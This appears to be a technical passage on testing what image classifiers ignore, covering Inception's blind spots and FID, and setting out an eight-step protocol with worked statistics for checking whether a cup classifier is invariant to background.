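Rousselot and colleagues conclude from the pictures and the ConvNeXt's accuracy that Inception's fibers have "no concerning qualities", which they say justifies using the network for FID. This conclusion has some support. With 1,000 classes, five random guesses would include the right one only 0.5% of the time, so the samples preserve a lot of information about the class. FID was also designed to compare generators, which usually aren't steered toward Inception's fibers.

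But 51.5% is weak support for that conclusion. The ConvNeXt missed the right class in nearly half of the Inception samples, compared with about 4% of real photographs. The diffusion model's general quality can't account for this, because the same model produced the DINOv2 samples, on which accuracy was 81.2%. Distance from the fiber doesn't explain much either, since the Inception samples were on average about 53% as far from their targets as the nearest real image was, compared with 47% for the DINOv2 samples. Inception may therefore ignore details that another classifier needs to recognize the object. If adversarial patterns caused the low accuracy instead, the samples would reveal little about which natural changes Inception ignores, and they could not show that its fibers are harmless.

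In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID substantially without improving the images, by matching how often Inception assigned generated and real images to each ImageNet class. The blind spot also matters when nobody exploits it deliberately. In the same paper, an ImageNet-pretrained version of the GAN FastGAN had an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, although people judged its images to be worse.

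One control is to repeat the check with a network trained in a different way. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) reported better FID scores for a compression method, then recomputed FID with features from SwAV, a self-supervised network, and found that the improvement remained. The same precaution applies to perceptual distances and automatic filters for unrealistic images, since these also depend on networks. Two networks can still miss the same errors, so people should also look at a sample of the images.

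### Testing the claim that a network ignores background

Suppose a researcher tests a cup classifier and wants to claim that it ignores background. The controls above lead to the following protocol.

1. State the claim so that it can fail. For example, when the background changes and the cup does not, the label changes in fewer than 1% of cases. Record the class scores as well as the labels.
2. Find out which backgrounds the generator can draw. Compare the objects in real and generated backgrounds, and either leave the missing kinds out of the claim or test them with photographs.
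3. Make several images from each photograph: an unedited reconstruction, a sham edit that redraws the same kind of background, and an edit with a new background. Also replace the cup with another object while keeping the background, to confirm that the network responds to something. Measure the changes inside and outside the cup's outline, since a background that hardly changed tests nothing.
4. Have people label all the images without knowing which are edited or how the network answered. Let them reject images that show no recognizable object.
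5. Compare the network's answer for the new background with its answers for the reconstruction and the sham edit. Use only pairs in which people see a cup both times and the network labels the reconstruction correctly. Report the excluded images separately.
6. Check the realism of the images with a network that is unrelated to the subject model and played no part in making them. Run a second classifier on them as well, to see whether it notices changes that the first one ignores.
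7. Search for harmful backgrounds as well as drawing them at random. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the standard ResNet-50 lost 13.3 points with random backgrounds and 29.9 with backgrounds made by adversarial guidance.
8. Repeat the test with a second generator, and then photograph real cups in front of different backgrounds.

Suppose the researcher starts with 400 photographs of cups and gives each one a new background. People no longer see a cup in 30 of the reconstructions, and the network mislabels another 10, which leaves 360. In 10 of the edited images, the new background has merged with the handle and people see a bowl. The network still answers "cup" for 8 of these. Those 8 are cases of excessive invariance, although counting unchanged labels alone would have classed them as successes.

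That leaves 350 valid pairs. If the label never changes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.9%, which supports the claim for backgrounds like those the generator drew. If the label changes in 3 pairs, the estimated rate is 0.9% and the upper limit is about 2.2%, so the researcher would need more photographs. Several backgrounds for the same cup don't count as independent pairs, because one unusual cup could account for all the changes.

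The sham edits, in which the generator redraws the same kind of background, help explain those 3 changes. If the sham edits change about as many labels, the network may be reacting to traces of generation. If they change none, the new backgrounds are the more likely cause. Even after a favorable result, the real photographs can disprove the claim as stated, for example if the network often mislabels cups on tiled floors and the generator never drew tiles. The researcher can then use controlled edits to test whether the tiles are responsible.
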